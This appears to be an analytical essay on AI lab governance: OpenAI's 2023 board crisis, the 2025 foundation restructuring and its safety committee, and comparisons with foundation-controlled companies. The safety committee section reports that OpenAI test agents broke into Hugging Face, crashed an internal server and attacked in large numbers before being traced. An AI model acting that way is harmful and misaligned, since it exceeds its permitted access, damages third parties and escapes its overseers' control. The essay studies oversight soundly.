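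In 2019 the nonprofit created a for-profit subsidiary to pay for computers and staff. *Non-profit motives* explains that investors could earn at most 100 times what they put in. Any profit above that went to the nonprofit. The nonprofit's directors would decide when OpenAI had achieved AGI. Microsoft, which invested about $13 billion, had rights only to technology developed before that point.

OpenAI's structure looked like much stronger protection against one-person control than shareholders have at Meta or SpaceX. Altman had no controlling stake and sat on the board as a director with no financial interest in the company. A nonprofit has no owners, so neither he nor Microsoft could vote its directors out. The independent directors held no equity, so they would lose no money if they slowed the company down. Any four of the six directors could dismiss him.

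Microsoft had one formal power. GeekWire, which reviewed more than 200 court documents, reports that Microsoft could veto mergers, a dissolution or changes to OpenAI's structure, because it had supplied 85% of the outside investors' money under the 2019 agreement. But it had no board seat and no say over who ran the company.

The board's composition was a weaker point, because three of the six directors worked for OpenAI: Altman; Greg Brockman, the company's president and the board's chair; and Ilya Sutskever, its chief scientist. The three outsiders were Adam D'Angelo, who runs the website Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, a researcher at Georgetown University. The outsiders needed one insider to join them to form a majority.

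Sutskever had been considering Altman's removal for at least a year. In the *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*, he says he was waiting until most of the board was "not obviously friendly with Sam", which happened after several directors left for other reasons. The remaining directors could not agree on new members. Adding two directors who sided with Altman would have turned the four-to-two majority against him into a tie.

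### From November 16 to November 22

On Thursday, November 16, Sutskever, D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner signed a document dismissing Altman and naming Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive, according to Field's *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster*. They told Murati that night.

The board told Altman he was fired at noon on Friday, Pacific time, and immediately published a statement. It said that he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board" and that this had hindered the directors' work (OpenAI, 2023). The board also removed Brockman as chairman but expected him to stay on as president. He quit within hours, and several senior researchers followed. Murati had warned Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, only 10 to 15 minutes before the board told Altman.

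By Saturday evening Microsoft's lawyers had prepared the papers for a new subsidiary, Microsoft RAI Inc., which could employ Altman and anyone who followed him. That weekend OpenAI's directors talked to Anthropic's leaders about a merger that would have put Anthropic in charge. Sutskever testified that he was "very unhappy" about the idea and that the other directors were much more supportive. The talks ended quickly because of practical obstacles.

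On Sunday the board announced that it stood by its decision. Murati, who was by then trying to bring Altman back, refused to sign the statement. That night the directors replaced her with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming site Twitch. Nadella then announced that Microsoft was ready to hire Altman, Brockman and members of their team.

OpenAI's employees responded with a letter in which they called for the board to resign and Altman to return, and threatened to leave for Microsoft. More than 750 eventually signed it, roughly 97% of a staff that the NZ Herald put at about 770. Murati signed first, and Sutskever had signed by Monday morning, four days after endorsing the decision to dismiss Altman.

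Negotiations on Tuesday turned to who would sit on a new board, and Altman consulted Microsoft's executives by text message. GeekWire's *Strong, strong no* reports that they rejected Diane Greene, who had run Google's cloud business, and Bing Gordon, a former Amazon director. Nadella acknowledged in court that he objected to both because of their ties to Microsoft's competitors.

Altman finally proposed a board of D'Angelo, the former Treasury secretary Larry Summers and Bret Taylor, a former chairman of Twitter. OpenAI announced the deal that night. By Wednesday, November 22, Altman was chief executive again, though not yet a director, and had accepted an internal investigation. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board, and only D'Angelo stayed.

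### Why the directors acted

In sworn accounts, the directors agreed on the main reason for dismissing Altman. Toner described a "pattern of behavior" involving his honesty and resistance to oversight, rather than a single cause. McCauley said the directors doubted they could trust what he told them, according to The Mendocino Voice (2026). She had thought OpenAI's structure could resist investor pressure, but it depended on managers keeping the board informed.

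McCauley agreed under questioning that six incidents had contributed to the decision, in an exchange Heath quotes in *‘Sideshow’ concerns and billionaire dreams*. Three were about safety reviews. In her account, Altman wrongly told the board that an internal safety panel had approved three additions to GPT-4, did not disclose a test of GPT-4 in India that had skipped the panel's review, and misreported the legal department's view on whether GPT-4 Turbo needed a review. She also blamed him for stalling the appointment of a safety expert to the board, releasing ChatGPT without telling the directors, and falsely claiming that she wanted Toner to leave.

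Altman disputes this account. He testified, "I was not trying to deceive the board", and blamed misunderstandings, according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*. He described ChatGPT as a research preview based on existing technology and said the board had discussed a chat product for months, but conceded that he probably had not emailed the directors about the release.

The evidence the directors relied on was also weaker than it appeared. Sutskever had sent the three outside directors a 52-page memo that accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying", but most or all of its screenshots came from Murati. He did not check her stories with the other people involved because, he testified, "it didn't occur to me". He later realised that he had only secondhand knowledge of the GPT-4 Turbo dispute. Murati stood by her criticism of Altman under oath but called her concerns "completely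 management related".

Microsoft's executives suspected a personal quarrel. Two days after the dismissal, Kevin Scott, the company's chief technology officer, wrote in an email that Sutskever had been "increasingly at odds with his boss" (Internal Tech Emails, 2026, *The fate of civilization is at stake*). That may help explain Sutskever's vote, but it cannot explain the votes of the other three directors, who had their own complaints. Toner testified, for instance, that Altman had not told the board he owned OpenAI's start-up investment fund, and that in April 2023 Altman and Brockman had looked for an excuse to remove D'Angelo.

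The testimony establishes that the four directors no longer trusted what Altman told them, but not whether he meant to mislead them.

### The 2024 review

In December 2023 a committee of the new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate. Its lawyers interviewed dozens of people and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. According to the summary OpenAI published in March 2024, they found that a breakdown of trust had led to the dismissal, rather than concerns about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances. They also found that the old board had acted within its discretion, but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal".

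WilmerHale also criticised the directors for dismissing Altman on a short timetable, without warning important partners, conducting a full inquiry or giving him a chance to respond. The directors had not expected to destabilise the company. Taylor, who now chaired the board, said they had acted in good faith. The board declared its full confidence in Altman and made him a director again.

OpenAI did not publish the full report (OODA Loop, *Sam Altman rejoins OpenAI board of directors*, 2024), so outsiders can't see which of the accusations WilmerHale examined or believed. The choice of people to oversee the review was also a problem. Altman had proposed Taylor and Summers as directors, and under the deal he outlined to Microsoft, Taylor would handle the investigation into Altman's firing. McCauley doubted Taylor could be impartial because she recalled him saying he had known Altman for a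 long time, but Sutskever testified that he had no reason to question Taylor's or Summers's independence.

The summary's distinction between trust and safety is too neat. WilmerHale may be right that the directors did not think any particular model was dangerous. But if McCauley's account is accurate, some of the statements they no longer trusted were about safety reviews. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, told the jury that a nonprofit board could not accept a chief executive who skipped a safety review and falsely said that none was needed, even if the model turned out to be safe. (Musk's lawyers were paying Schizer, and he was assuming facts that they still had to prove.)

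### Why the board gave way

The board reversed its own decision, and no court, regulator or shareholder overruled it. Taylor testified that the outgoing directors appointed the new ones, and Nadella testified that they could have ignored his opinions about candidates. The directors gave way because holding out would have left them with very little to govern. Four things put them in that position, and better legal drafting could have changed some of those things.

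The directors never publicly explained what Altman had done. Nadella testified that he could not get clear answers from them either, and called the affair "amateur city", according to Courthouse News' *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI ‘amateur city’ in Musk-Altman feud*. The directors heard that Altman and Brockman were phoning employees to say there had been "an evil coup". Most staff therefore heard details from only one side.

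OpenAI's bylaws could have required the board to give written reasons for any dismissal, or to get an outside investigation first except in an emergency. The directors could have done either without a rule. But a detailed explanation would probably have exposed Murati as a source, and she might soon have been working for Altman again. Strong protection for executives who report on their boss would have helped more than requiring the board to publish its reasons. In 2024 the new board set up an anonymous hotline for whistleblowers, which is a start, but a chief executive can often guess which colleague saw a particular conversation.

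The board also had no successor who could hold the staff together. OpenAI had three different chief executives in five days. The directors gave Murati less than a day to prepare, and Toner testified that Murati would not do the job unless the board could "legitimize" its decision. Toner thought Murati's own support would have legitimized it. She said Murati was waiting to find out which side would win and didn't realize how much her own choice would influence the outcome.

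A charter can require a board to keep a deputy ready, with the access and information needed to take over the same day, but it can't make employees follow that person. Preparing a successor also means telling more people, who could alert the chief executive. Sutskever had kept his memo from Altman because he feared that Altman, if he learned of the board's discussions, would "find a way to make them disappear".

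Microsoft's offer to hire all of OpenAI's staff did the most to make their threat to leave believable. Toner testified that the offer "changed the calculus" for the board (Luciano-Adams, 2026, *Microsoft CEO Testifies in Oakland Trial, Defends Partnership with OpenAI*). *Microsoft CEO Defends Role In OpenAI's Rehiring Of Altman* (Atkins, 2026) reports that Nadella denied demanding Altman's reinstatement but acknowledged offering up to $29 billion to bring him and others to Microsoft. About $4 billion of that would have covered Sutskever's vested shares. Salesforce, a business software company, offered to match the pay of anyone who left, but only Microsoft combined the money with large numbers of AI chips and a licence to OpenAI's technology.

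OpenAI could have weakened this threat with a contract term ending Microsoft's licence if Microsoft hired more than, say, 20 OpenAI employees within a year of a change of chief executive. OpenAI needed Microsoft's money, so Microsoft might have refused the term or demanded a lot in return. Restricting the employees instead would have been harder, because California law voids most agreements that stop people from joining a competitor.

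Finally, the staff had a financial reason to want Altman back. Thrive Capital, an investment firm, was leading an offer to buy employees' shares at a price that valued OpenAI at $86 billion. The offer was due to close in early December, but Fortune (2023) judged it "as good as dead" without Altman. If he returned, employees could probably sell their shares. If he did not, they could move to Microsoft, which had costed a plan to match their pay and unvested equity. Signing the letter made his return more likely, and it carried little personal risk once hundreds of colleagues had signed.

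Many employees plainly admired Altman, and the money at stake doesn't prove that they were insincere. But the board could have reduced the money's influence by approving share sales only if the buyers committed to purchase regardless of who was chief executive. Buyers would have paid less on those terms, and staff might have resented that. Of the four causes, the share sales and Microsoft's offer depended most on contracts that OpenAI could have negotiated differently in advance. The board's silence and the lack of a successor were mainly failures of preparation.

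### Failure of nerve, or a proper check?

One reading is that the directors had the legal power to remove Altman but failed to keep it. Nobody could force them out, and Murati told Altman during the crisis that the directors "don't care if everyone quits". When executives warned that OpenAI would be destroyed without Altman, Toner replied, according to Sutskever, that this could be consistent with its mission. A nonprofit created to make AI safe might do better to close than to build something dangerous.

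Closing OpenAI would not have stopped its work, because its employees would have continued it at Microsoft, where shareholders elect the board and no nonprofit could halt them. Sutskever said he changed sides because he thought OpenAI would be destroyed. A director who cared only about safety could also have decided to change sides.

On the other reading, the staff and Microsoft were right to stop four people from wrecking a company after a poor decision. Sutskever's testimony supports this view. He called the process "rushed" and the board "inexperienced", and he had not verified the central allegations. A board that can dismiss anyone without explanation is itself a small group with great power, and it is healthy if others can refuse to accept its decisions.

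Yet the people who overruled the board were not in a position to judge its reasons. Most employees had not seen the evidence, and nearly all of them stood to gain from Altman's return. Murati, who had supplied much of the evidence, signed their letter. Nadella said that he did not think safety was the problem and that he had mostly suggested general business leaders for the new board. The directors could not run OpenAI without its staff, as the revolt showed, but it did not settle whether Altman had misled the board. Anthropic's employee vote on one of its directors could have the same defect unless staff see the trustees' evidence first.

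The first reading is more convincing about the structure, and the second is more convincing about how the directors used it. The directors may have been right to distrust Altman but unprepared to replace him.

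## OpenAI's foundation and the conditions set by two states

After Altman's return in November 2023, OpenAI's nonprofit still controlled the company. In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to end that control. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities in their states, pressed for a different plan. The one they accepted in October 2025 left the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, in charge. The foundation appoints all of the company's directors, and one of its committees can stop a model's release. But most of the people who hold these powers also sit on the company's board.

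### From the first plan to the final one

Under the December 2024 plan, a new public benefit corporation would have run OpenAI's business, while the nonprofit paid for charitable work in health care, education and science. Not For Private Gain, a coalition of critics, said in its *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) that the nonprofit would have had no more say over the company than any other minority shareholder. The attorneys general would also have lost most of their influence, because they oversee charities and the charity would no longer have made decisions about AI.

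Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, opened a review in October 2024. In February 2025 OpenAI was considering special voting rights for the nonprofit, though *OpenAI considers new powers for its nonprofit board* (Nolan, 2025) reported that the aim was to fend off a hostile bid from Musk. In April a group of charities, labour leaders and foundations petitioned California to protect OpenAI's charitable assets. OpenAI announced in May that the nonprofit would keep control after all. The Delaware Department of Justice credits this change to prompting by Jennings and California's attorney general, Rob Bonta (*AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization*, 2025).

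OpenAI still rejected the petition. Its lawyers told Bonta in *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025) that the petitioners had "serious misconceptions" about its charitable focus. Not For Private Gain objected that under the revised plan the company's directors would have no overriding duty to the mission of ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity. The states' final conditions partly met this objection.

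Bonta's office signed a memorandum with OpenAI on October 27, 2025, and Jennings announced the next day that she would not oppose the deal. The table, which draws on Not For Private Gain's comparison, shows what changed.

| | Before the restructuring | December 2024 plan | October 2025 result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nonprofit's power over the business | Ran it directly | That of a minority shareholder | Appoints the board and approves safety decisions |
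| Does the mission outrank profit? | Yes | No | Only on safety and security |
| Control of AGI | Reserved for the nonprofit | None | None beyond the powers above |
| Nonprofit's financial stake | About 2%, plus all profit above the investors' caps | Reportedly 9–19% | 26%, plus a warrant |

The foundation's 26% stake was worth about $130 billion at closing. The warrant will give it more shares if the share price rises at least tenfold within 15 years. Not For Private Gain raises the concern that this rewards the foundation for favouring speed when caution would serve the public better.

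By September 2026 the foundation's stake was worth close to $200 billion, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), but its percentage today is less certain. Stokel-Walker still put it at 26% in November, which would be worth about $222 billion at the $852 billion valuation of OpenAI that Fortune (2026) gave for June. New share issues may have reduced the stake to around 23%, or the $200 billion may be a cautious estimate.

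### How the foundation controls the board

The foundation controls the company through a special class of stock called Class N, which is unrelated to the nonvoting Class N shares that Amazon and Google hold in Anthropic. Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), the foundation's board alone appoints the company's directors as long as the foundation holds this stock, and it can also remove them. Bracy (2026) points out in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status* that the Class N stock is separate from the 26% stake, so the foundation could sell all of its ordinary shares and still choose the board.

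Not For Private Gain reports that the company's shareholders can also remove directors by a two-thirds vote, although shareholders other than the foundation can't remove more than a third of the board in any 12 months. If every share has one vote and the foundation votes its 26% against a removal, about 90% of the remaining votes would have to favour it. If the foundation had sold its ordinary shares, 67% would be enough. Even then, the foundation rather than the investors would choose the replacements.

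The company also needs the foundation's written approval for six kinds of decision. These include changing its mission, selling the company, and harming the rights of the Class N stock. It also needs approval to create shares that vote on directors, except for Class B common stock. This last requirement matters most for preventing one-person control, because without the foundation's agreement the company should not be able to give its chief executive the kind of shares that Musk has at SpaceX.

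The foundation can still give up its control, because the memorandum leaves the decision to relinquish the Class N stock to the foundation's own board. The foundation must give California at least 21 days' written notice before it consents to a change of control, a new mission for the company, a material cut in its Class N rights or a move of either headquarters out of the state. Delaware obtained similar notice of most of these changes. California can hire experts at the foundation's expense to study a proposal, and a notice that leaves out required information doesn't count as filed. But the memorandum gives the state no veto, so the attorney general would have to use the notice period to dissuade the directors from surrendering control or to prepare a lawsuit.

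### A duty to ignore investors on some questions

Directors of a public benefit corporation must normally balance shareholders' financial interests against other interests, including the public benefit. On "safety and security issues", OpenAI's charter instead requires its directors to consider only the mission, and not shareholders' financial interests.

This duty is much stronger than the one Anthropic's directors have, but its reach depends on what counts as safety and security, and OpenAI has not published a definition. Not For Private Gain criticizes the duty for not explicitly covering other decisions where profit and the mission can conflict, such as lobbying.

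It is hard to say whether dismissing a chief executive is a safety issue. If the directors distrusted Altman because he had misled them about a safety review, they could call his removal a safety issue and disregard the cost to investors. If they distrusted him for general dishonesty, they might have to consider that cost. The law firm that reviewed the 2023 dismissal made much the same distinction between trust and safety, and a lawyer for unhappy investors would probably make it again. But on the foundation's board, the same people owe their duties to the nonprofit, its mission and the public on every question, so the dismissal would be easier to defend if they acted as that board.

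### The Safety and Security Committee

The foundation's Safety and Security Committee oversees how the company develops and deploys its models. It can order the company to reduce a risk and can halt a release even when the model passes OpenAI's own risk thresholds. The memorandum also required the company to sign a contract giving the committee an "effective approval right" over actions related to safety and security. Neither that contract nor the 2024 board resolution that defines the committee's authority is public.

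Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, chairs the committee. In September 2024 its other members were Adam D'Angelo, the only director who kept his seat after the 2023 crisis; Paul Nakasone, a retired general; and Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony. Paul Christiano joined two years later. If nobody has left the committee, three of its five members also sit on the company's board.

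Kolter testified in Musk's lawsuit in May 2026 that the committee had "formally requested a delay" of a model twice, and that its requests for more information had delayed others. This is better evidence that the committee uses its powers than exists for Anthropic's trust, but it leaves out which models the committee delayed, for how long and why. Kolter recalled no pushback, so his testimony also doesn't show what would happen if the chief executive resisted a delay.

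A harder test came that summer, when agents OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI's responders had linked suspicious activity to the test on June 27 but advised that stopping it "was not required". On July 4 the agents crashed an internal server. OpenAI patched it and resumed the tests three days later. About 700 agents then took part in the attack on Hugging Face, and OpenAI took a week to realise its own models were responsible.

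Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether the committee heard about any of this before the attack. OpenAI has since said that the committee is overseeing the investigation. The power to halt a release would not have helped, because the agents did their damage during testing. The committee's approval right may be broad enough to stop a dangerous test, but it works only if staff must ask before running one, or at least report when one goes wrong.

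Kolter's access to information has a related gap. He may attend all meetings of the company's board and its committees, and he receives whatever the company's directors receive. If managers fail to tell those directors about an escaped agent, he will not automatically find out. A rule requiring staff to report every such escape to the committee's chair within a day would close much of this gap.

The committee also seems to lack staff. Not For Private Gain found no public evidence, as of September 2026, that the foundation employed anyone to help oversee the company, and the foundation had no chief executive. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the foundation was a "grantmaking organization" and that the company was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety". Yet the company is legally required to lend the foundation any employees, models and other resources it reasonably needs,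 free of charge. If the two disagree about what is reasonable, the foundation's board decides, so the foundation could demand a team of full-time investigators.

### Two boards, mostly the same people

Longterm Wiki's *OpenAI Foundation — key-event* lists eight foundation directors in October 2025: Taylor, D'Angelo, Nakasone, Seligman, Kolter, Altman, Sue Desmond-Hellmann and Adebayo Ogunlesi. All except Kolter also sat on the company's board. In July 2026 David Vélez of the digital bank Nubank and Robin Vince of the bank BNY joined both boards. Their companies are OpenAI customers. If no one has left, Christiano's arrival in September brings the foundation's board to 11 directors, including all nine of the company's directors.

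Kolter stays off the company's board because both states insisted on it. As a director of the foundation alone, he has no duty to the company's investors that could pull against the mission. The states also required a second foundation-only director within a year, and Christiano arrived about a month before the deadline. (California's version refers to "at least one current NFP director", meaning a director of the nonprofit. Read strictly, that might have required somebody already on both boards in 2025 to leave the company's, but Not For Private Gain does not read it that way.)

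Christiano joined the committee as a specialist in making AI systems do what people intend. He led OpenAI's research on this from 2017 to 2021 and later evaluated frontier models for the US government. He still advises the government, but the OpenAI Foundation says that in that role he will recuse himself from model evaluations and anything involving OpenAI. He is a non-voting observer on the company's board.

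His arrival also changed the vote calculation for dismissing Altman. The company's board can presumably dismiss the chief executive, as boards normally can, and the foundation can replace that board. The last column applies Delaware's default rules on attendance and voting.

| Board | Directors | Votes needed if all attend | Fewest votes that could suffice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Company | 9 | 5 | 3 |
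| Foundation | 11 | 6 | 4 |

Removing Altman therefore takes five votes when every director attends, compared with four of six in 2023. Three would be enough only if four directors missed the meeting, which is unlikely in a dispute of this kind.

If the eight other company directors split evenly over removing Altman, he could survive 5–4 by voting for himself. On the foundation's board, Kolter and Christiano could join the four dissenters and win 6–5. That majority could then replace one of Altman's supporters on the company's board with someone willing to dismiss him. Before Christiano joined, the same dispute would have ended in a 5–5 tie at the foundation. Kolter's vote alone could never have changed the result, and Christiano's makes a difference only when the company's board is this closely divided.

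Moving several more directors off the company's board would do more for the foundation's independence than the annual training the states required for people with two roles. If only Taylor and Altman served on both boards, for example, nine of the foundation's 11 directors could judge the company's decisions without having approved them.

Ellen Aprill, an emerita professor of tax law at Loyola Law School, told Stokel-Walker that the conditions protect the public better than earlier proposals, which would have left the nonprofit mainly handing out grants. But she said of directors who sit on both boards that "it’s hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". She also said outsiders can't easily tell how well a company is governed, since it has to disclose so little. The memorandum requires OpenAI to report publicly each year on its progress towards the mission. As of September 2026,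 OpenAI had not yet published its first report.

### OpenAI's case for the structure

OpenAI argues that the restructuring lets it raise money and keep talented staff while giving the mission a stronger role in governance than it has at any other company in the industry. The foundation now owns ordinary equity, so it shares in the company's growth like other shareholders and can spend the proceeds on charity. When it appointed Christiano, the foundation said its governance was stronger with people "prepared to challenge prevailing assumptions".

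Much of OpenAI's claim about formal powers is right. The foundation chooses every director, while Anthropic's trust chooses only four of seven. No other frontier lab is known to have a committee with an explicit right to stop a release over the chief executive's objection. The claim is weaker on who exercises these powers, since Anthropic's trustees don't sit on the board they elect.

Jesse Fried, a Harvard law professor, has nearly the opposite worry. He told Gioino (2026), in *Harvard Law*, that OpenAI's directors are no more constrained than they were in 2023. He compares them with the independent directors of Ben & Jerry's, the ice cream maker, whose owner, Unilever, could not easily remove them. In 2021 those directors refused to renew the licence of the company that sold the ice cream in Israel. After boycotts and lawsuits, Unilever overrode them and gave the licensee permanent rights.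 Fried prefers Anthropic's design because a large enough majority of its investors can abolish the trust, which should make the trustees more cautious.

His example is a good warning that people with more money can respond to a legal right by getting around it, as Microsoft did with its offer in 2023. But his remedy would give investors more power over the foundation, and OpenAI's investors were among those who wanted Altman back.

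### Going public

OpenAI filed confidentially for a stock market listing in June 2026. In September, Altman called it an "ill-advised moment to go public", and Garfinkle (2026), in *Sam Altman says OpenAI’s IPO window has been pushed to 2027*, reported the delay. In November, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said the company expected to be ready in 2027, according to Kitson (2026), in *OpenAI expects to be ready for an IPO in 2027*.

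Going public would not by itself end the foundation's right to choose the board. Altman promised in October that "we will still have a nonprofit that governs us" and that the mission would come before the share price. New shares would dilute the foundation's ordinary stake and make the two-thirds vote to remove directors slightly easier to win, but the foundation would still choose their replacements.

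OpenAI would probably qualify as a controlled company, but the memorandum would still require a majority of the company's board to be independent, and its audit, pay and nominating committees to consist only of independent directors. OpenAI therefore could not give Altman a seat on its nominating committee like the one Daniela Amodei has at Anthropic. However, the company's board decides which directors count as independent.

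Altman confirmed in an interview that he has no direct equity in OpenAI, only a small exposure through an old investment (Dina, 2026, *Sam Altman says OpenAI will put its mission before its share price*). He now regards taking no stock as a mistake. He is not publicly known to have been offered special voting shares, but OpenAI's filing is confidential and could include them. Ordinary stock would give him wealth and a small vote. Shares that let him elect directors would need the foundation's consent, and California would have to receive notice if they materially reduced the foundation's rights.

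Fried thinks OpenAI may ask the states to loosen the conditions if investors won't pay a good price for shares in a company that a charity controls. No such request is publicly known. Bracy's coalition wants regulators to act first, and has asked the SEC to pause the listing, or attach conditions to it, until OpenAI fully discloses how its governance could hurt investors. Bracy also reports that California's attorney general has confirmed a continuing investigation of OpenAI.

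The states could most safely refuse changes before the listing, while OpenAI still wants a clean prospectus and has few public shareholders to complain. Afterwards, pension funds and small investors would own shares whose price might rise if the foundation gave up its power, so the attorneys general would face pressure from them as well as from the company.

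## Foundations and trusts that have long controlled companies

Bodies with no owners controlled large companies long before OpenAI and Anthropic adopted the design. Danish foundations have controlled large businesses for generations, a trust for a Pennsylvania school controls the chocolate maker Hershey, and charitable trusts control India's Tata group. But two Harvard researchers, Fried and Reiter, think the AI labs' version is unusually risky. Their paper *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry’s Risk* (2026), which is the basis for Jesse Fried's comments to Fortune, compares OpenAI's foundation with the board of Ben & Jerry's, which fought the company's owner for more than four years. The older cases help test this argument and explain when such a body can overrule the people who run a company.

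### How an industrial foundation holds control

An industrial foundation is a foundation that holds a controlling stake in a business. The company's founder gives the foundation shares, often late in life or by will, and cannot take them back. Nobody owns the foundation, so nobody can sell it, inherit it or demand dividends from it. *Industrial foundations as long-term owners* (Thomsen, Poulsen and colleagues, 2018) explains that the foundation's charter usually makes keeping the company its most important aim, and that the foundation can't dissolve itself while that aim remains valid, unless it goes bankrupt.

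Many of these foundations rely on dual-class shares. The Novo Nordisk Foundation (2025) owns a little over a quarter of Novo Nordisk, the drug company that makes Wegovy, but has more than 70% of the votes. It holds these votes through Novo Holdings, an investment company that owns special shares with ten times as many votes as ordinary ones. A foundation doesn't die, retire or have heirs, so most of the usual triggers for a sunset clause would never end its control.

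The foundation's board normally chooses its own new members, as Anthropic's trustees do, though members of the founding family often keep seats. In Denmark, a public agency called the Danish Business Authority registers and supervises industrial foundations. A foundation needs official consent to change its charter. The authority can remove board members in serious cases, but it does not tell foundations how to run their companies.

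The model is much rarer in the United States. One reason, according to Thomsen and colleagues, is that American law imposes heavy penalties on foundations with a controlling interest of 20% or more in a business.

### Do foundation-owned companies do better?

Economists long expected these companies to perform badly, because no outsider can dismiss the foundation's board and board members gain nothing personally from higher profits. *Foundation Ownership and Economic Performance* (Thomsen, 1996) examined the 300 largest Danish companies between 1982 and 1992 and found that the foundation-owned ones did slightly better than the rest. *Foundation Ownership and Firm Performance* (2023), a review of research from Scandinavia, the Netherlands, Germany, Italy and the United States, also concludes that the model is financially sustainable, but that success needs "a climate of good governance that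 cannot be taken for granted".

The more detailed 2018 study, by Thomsen and colleagues, followed 394 Danish foundation-owned companies from 2003 to 2012 and compared them with about 50,000 others. It estimated that foundation-owned companies had a 30% chance of surviving past the age of 40, against 10% for other companies. After controlling for size, profits and industry, the researchers found that foundation-owned companies that had not recently made a loss had about 36% lower odds of closing or being absorbed in a given year. Their odds were 29% lower than those of family-owned companies, but that difference could easily have been due to chance.

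The figures on executive departures are more relevant to controlling a chief executive. Foundation-owned companies lost an average of 0.13 executives a year, compared with 0.07 at other companies, but they also had more executives. After adjusting for that, they had 0.07 fewer departures a year than similar companies. This difference disappeared in the year after a financial loss, when foundation-owned companies had more departures than family-owned ones, perhaps because a family finds it hard to dismiss one of its own. The data don't separate dismissals from resignations, but they don't support the idea that foundations leave failing managers alone.

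Selection could explain much of the survival gap. Founders typically set up a foundation when the company is already about 30 years old, so businesses that failed young never had the chance to become foundation-owned. Thomsen and colleagues try to correct for this by comparing only companies that had reached 30. Of these, 80% of the ordinary companies had disappeared by age 60, but only 30% of the foundation-owned ones. That comparison is fairer but still flawed, because if a founder hands over a company when it is 50 years old, its survival from 30 to 50 can't be credited to the foundation.

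The two groups also differed in size from the start, with the foundation-owned companies averaging 817 employees and the others 38. The main results held among larger companies, but Thomsen and colleagues acknowledge that founders may choose this structure because a company is already stable and managed for the long term. They argue against forcing companies to adopt it.

AI labs differ in two ways from the companies that suit foundation ownership. A foundation that wants to keep its stake can't easily raise money by selling shares, so the model works best for businesses that can fund their own growth, whereas OpenAI needs vast sums from investors. An industrial foundation also exists chiefly to keep its company going, but a guardian at an AI lab may have to delay the lab's most profitable product or even close the business. The Danish data don't show how often a foundation would do that.

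### Novo Nordisk replaces its board

In 2025 Novo Nordisk appointed a new chief executive, Mike Doustdar, to revive sales of Wegovy. The company's directors wanted to add a few people with new skills to the board and otherwise keep it the same, but the foundation wanted a much larger change, and they could not agree. On October 21 the directors called a special shareholder meeting, citing the foundation's majority of the votes as one reason in a statement quoted by Pharmaceutical Executive (2025).

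At the meeting on November 14, the chair, the vice chair and five other directors stepped down, according to Novo Nordisk (2025). Of the eight directors shareholders had elected, only Kasim Kutay, the head of Novo Holdings, remained. Four directors elected by employees also stayed. Lars Rebien Sørensen, who already chaired the foundation, became chair of the company.

The foundation replaced most of the board of Novo Nordisk, one of Europe's largest companies, in 24 days and without a lawsuit. The old directors knew they would lose a vote, and the foundation had a replacement chair who had run the company for 16 years. In 2023, OpenAI's directors were unprepared and had no successor whom staff would follow. But the foundation was backing Novo Nordisk's chief executive, so the episode doesn't show how employees would have reacted if it had dismissed a popular one.

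### Hershey's trustees try to sell

The trust that controls Hershey once wanted to give up control, but a state official stopped it. The company's founder left his controlling shares to the trust, which pays for a school for children in need. The trustees choose their own successors and can elect every Hershey director. In July 2002, with more than half of the trust's money invested in Hershey, they decided to sell. Hershey's share price rose from $62.50 to $78.30 on the news, and the chewing gum maker Wrigley eventually offered about $12.5 billion.

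Workers and residents feared the sale would hurt the town built around Hershey's factory. Pennsylvania's attorney general, Mike Fisher, who was running for governor, asked a court to stop the sale and won a temporary injunction in September. Two weeks later the trustees voted 10–7 to abandon the sale. In a study that Fried and Reiter cite, law professors Jonathan Klick and Robert Sitkoff estimated that blocking the sale cost Hershey's shareholders about $2.7 billion.

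Hershey's experience suggests that an attorney general who acts quickly could stop OpenAI's foundation from surrendering its special stock. But an attorney general may have aims other than the charity's purpose. Fisher was protecting local jobs in an election year, while the trust's duty was to the school, which might have been safer with its money spread across many companies.

### Tata's trusts remove a chairman

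Charitable trusts own about two-thirds of Tata Sons, the holding company of India's Tata group. In 2016, the company's rules allowed the trusts to nominate a third of its directors and required those nominees' support for important decisions. Cyrus Mistry, whose family owned about 18% of the holding company, had been chairman since 2012. He complained that trustees, including his predecessor Ratan Tata, interfered in business decisions.

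On October 24, 2016, six of the nine directors voted to remove Mistry as chairman with almost no warning. The trusts supported the decision. Ratan Tata, who chaired the main trusts, took over as interim chairman for four months. Mistry sued, and in December 2019 an appeal tribunal ordered his reinstatement, but India's Supreme Court ruled against him in March 2021.

Tata's directors dismissed their chairman, Cyrus Mistry, about as abruptly as OpenAI's directors dismissed Sam Altman, but Tata's decision lasted. The trusts held most of the shares, so Mistry had no larger investor to turn to. An experienced replacement started the same day, and no rival was offering to hire the whole workforce. It is less clear whether the trusts were removing a poor chairman or helping a former one regain control.

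### Ben & Jerry's directors fight their owner

When the consumer goods group Unilever bought Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it agreed to a board of 11 directors, nine of whom chose their own successors. Only a majority of the nine could have one of them removed. The nine had primary responsibility for Ben & Jerry's social mission and could block uses of its trademark that they reasonably thought would damage the brand. Unilever appointed the chief executive and controlled finances and operations.

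For two decades the two sides kept their disputes private. The directors say they persuaded Unilever in 2008 to keep a Vermont factory open. Then in July 2021 they announced that they would not renew the contract of the company's Israeli licensee, because they did not want Ben & Jerry's sold in the occupied Palestinian territories. Against the directors' wishes, the chief executive also promised to stay in Israel "through a different arrangement". Employees answered to the chief executive, so the directors did not control the company's website and sent their objections to NBC instead.

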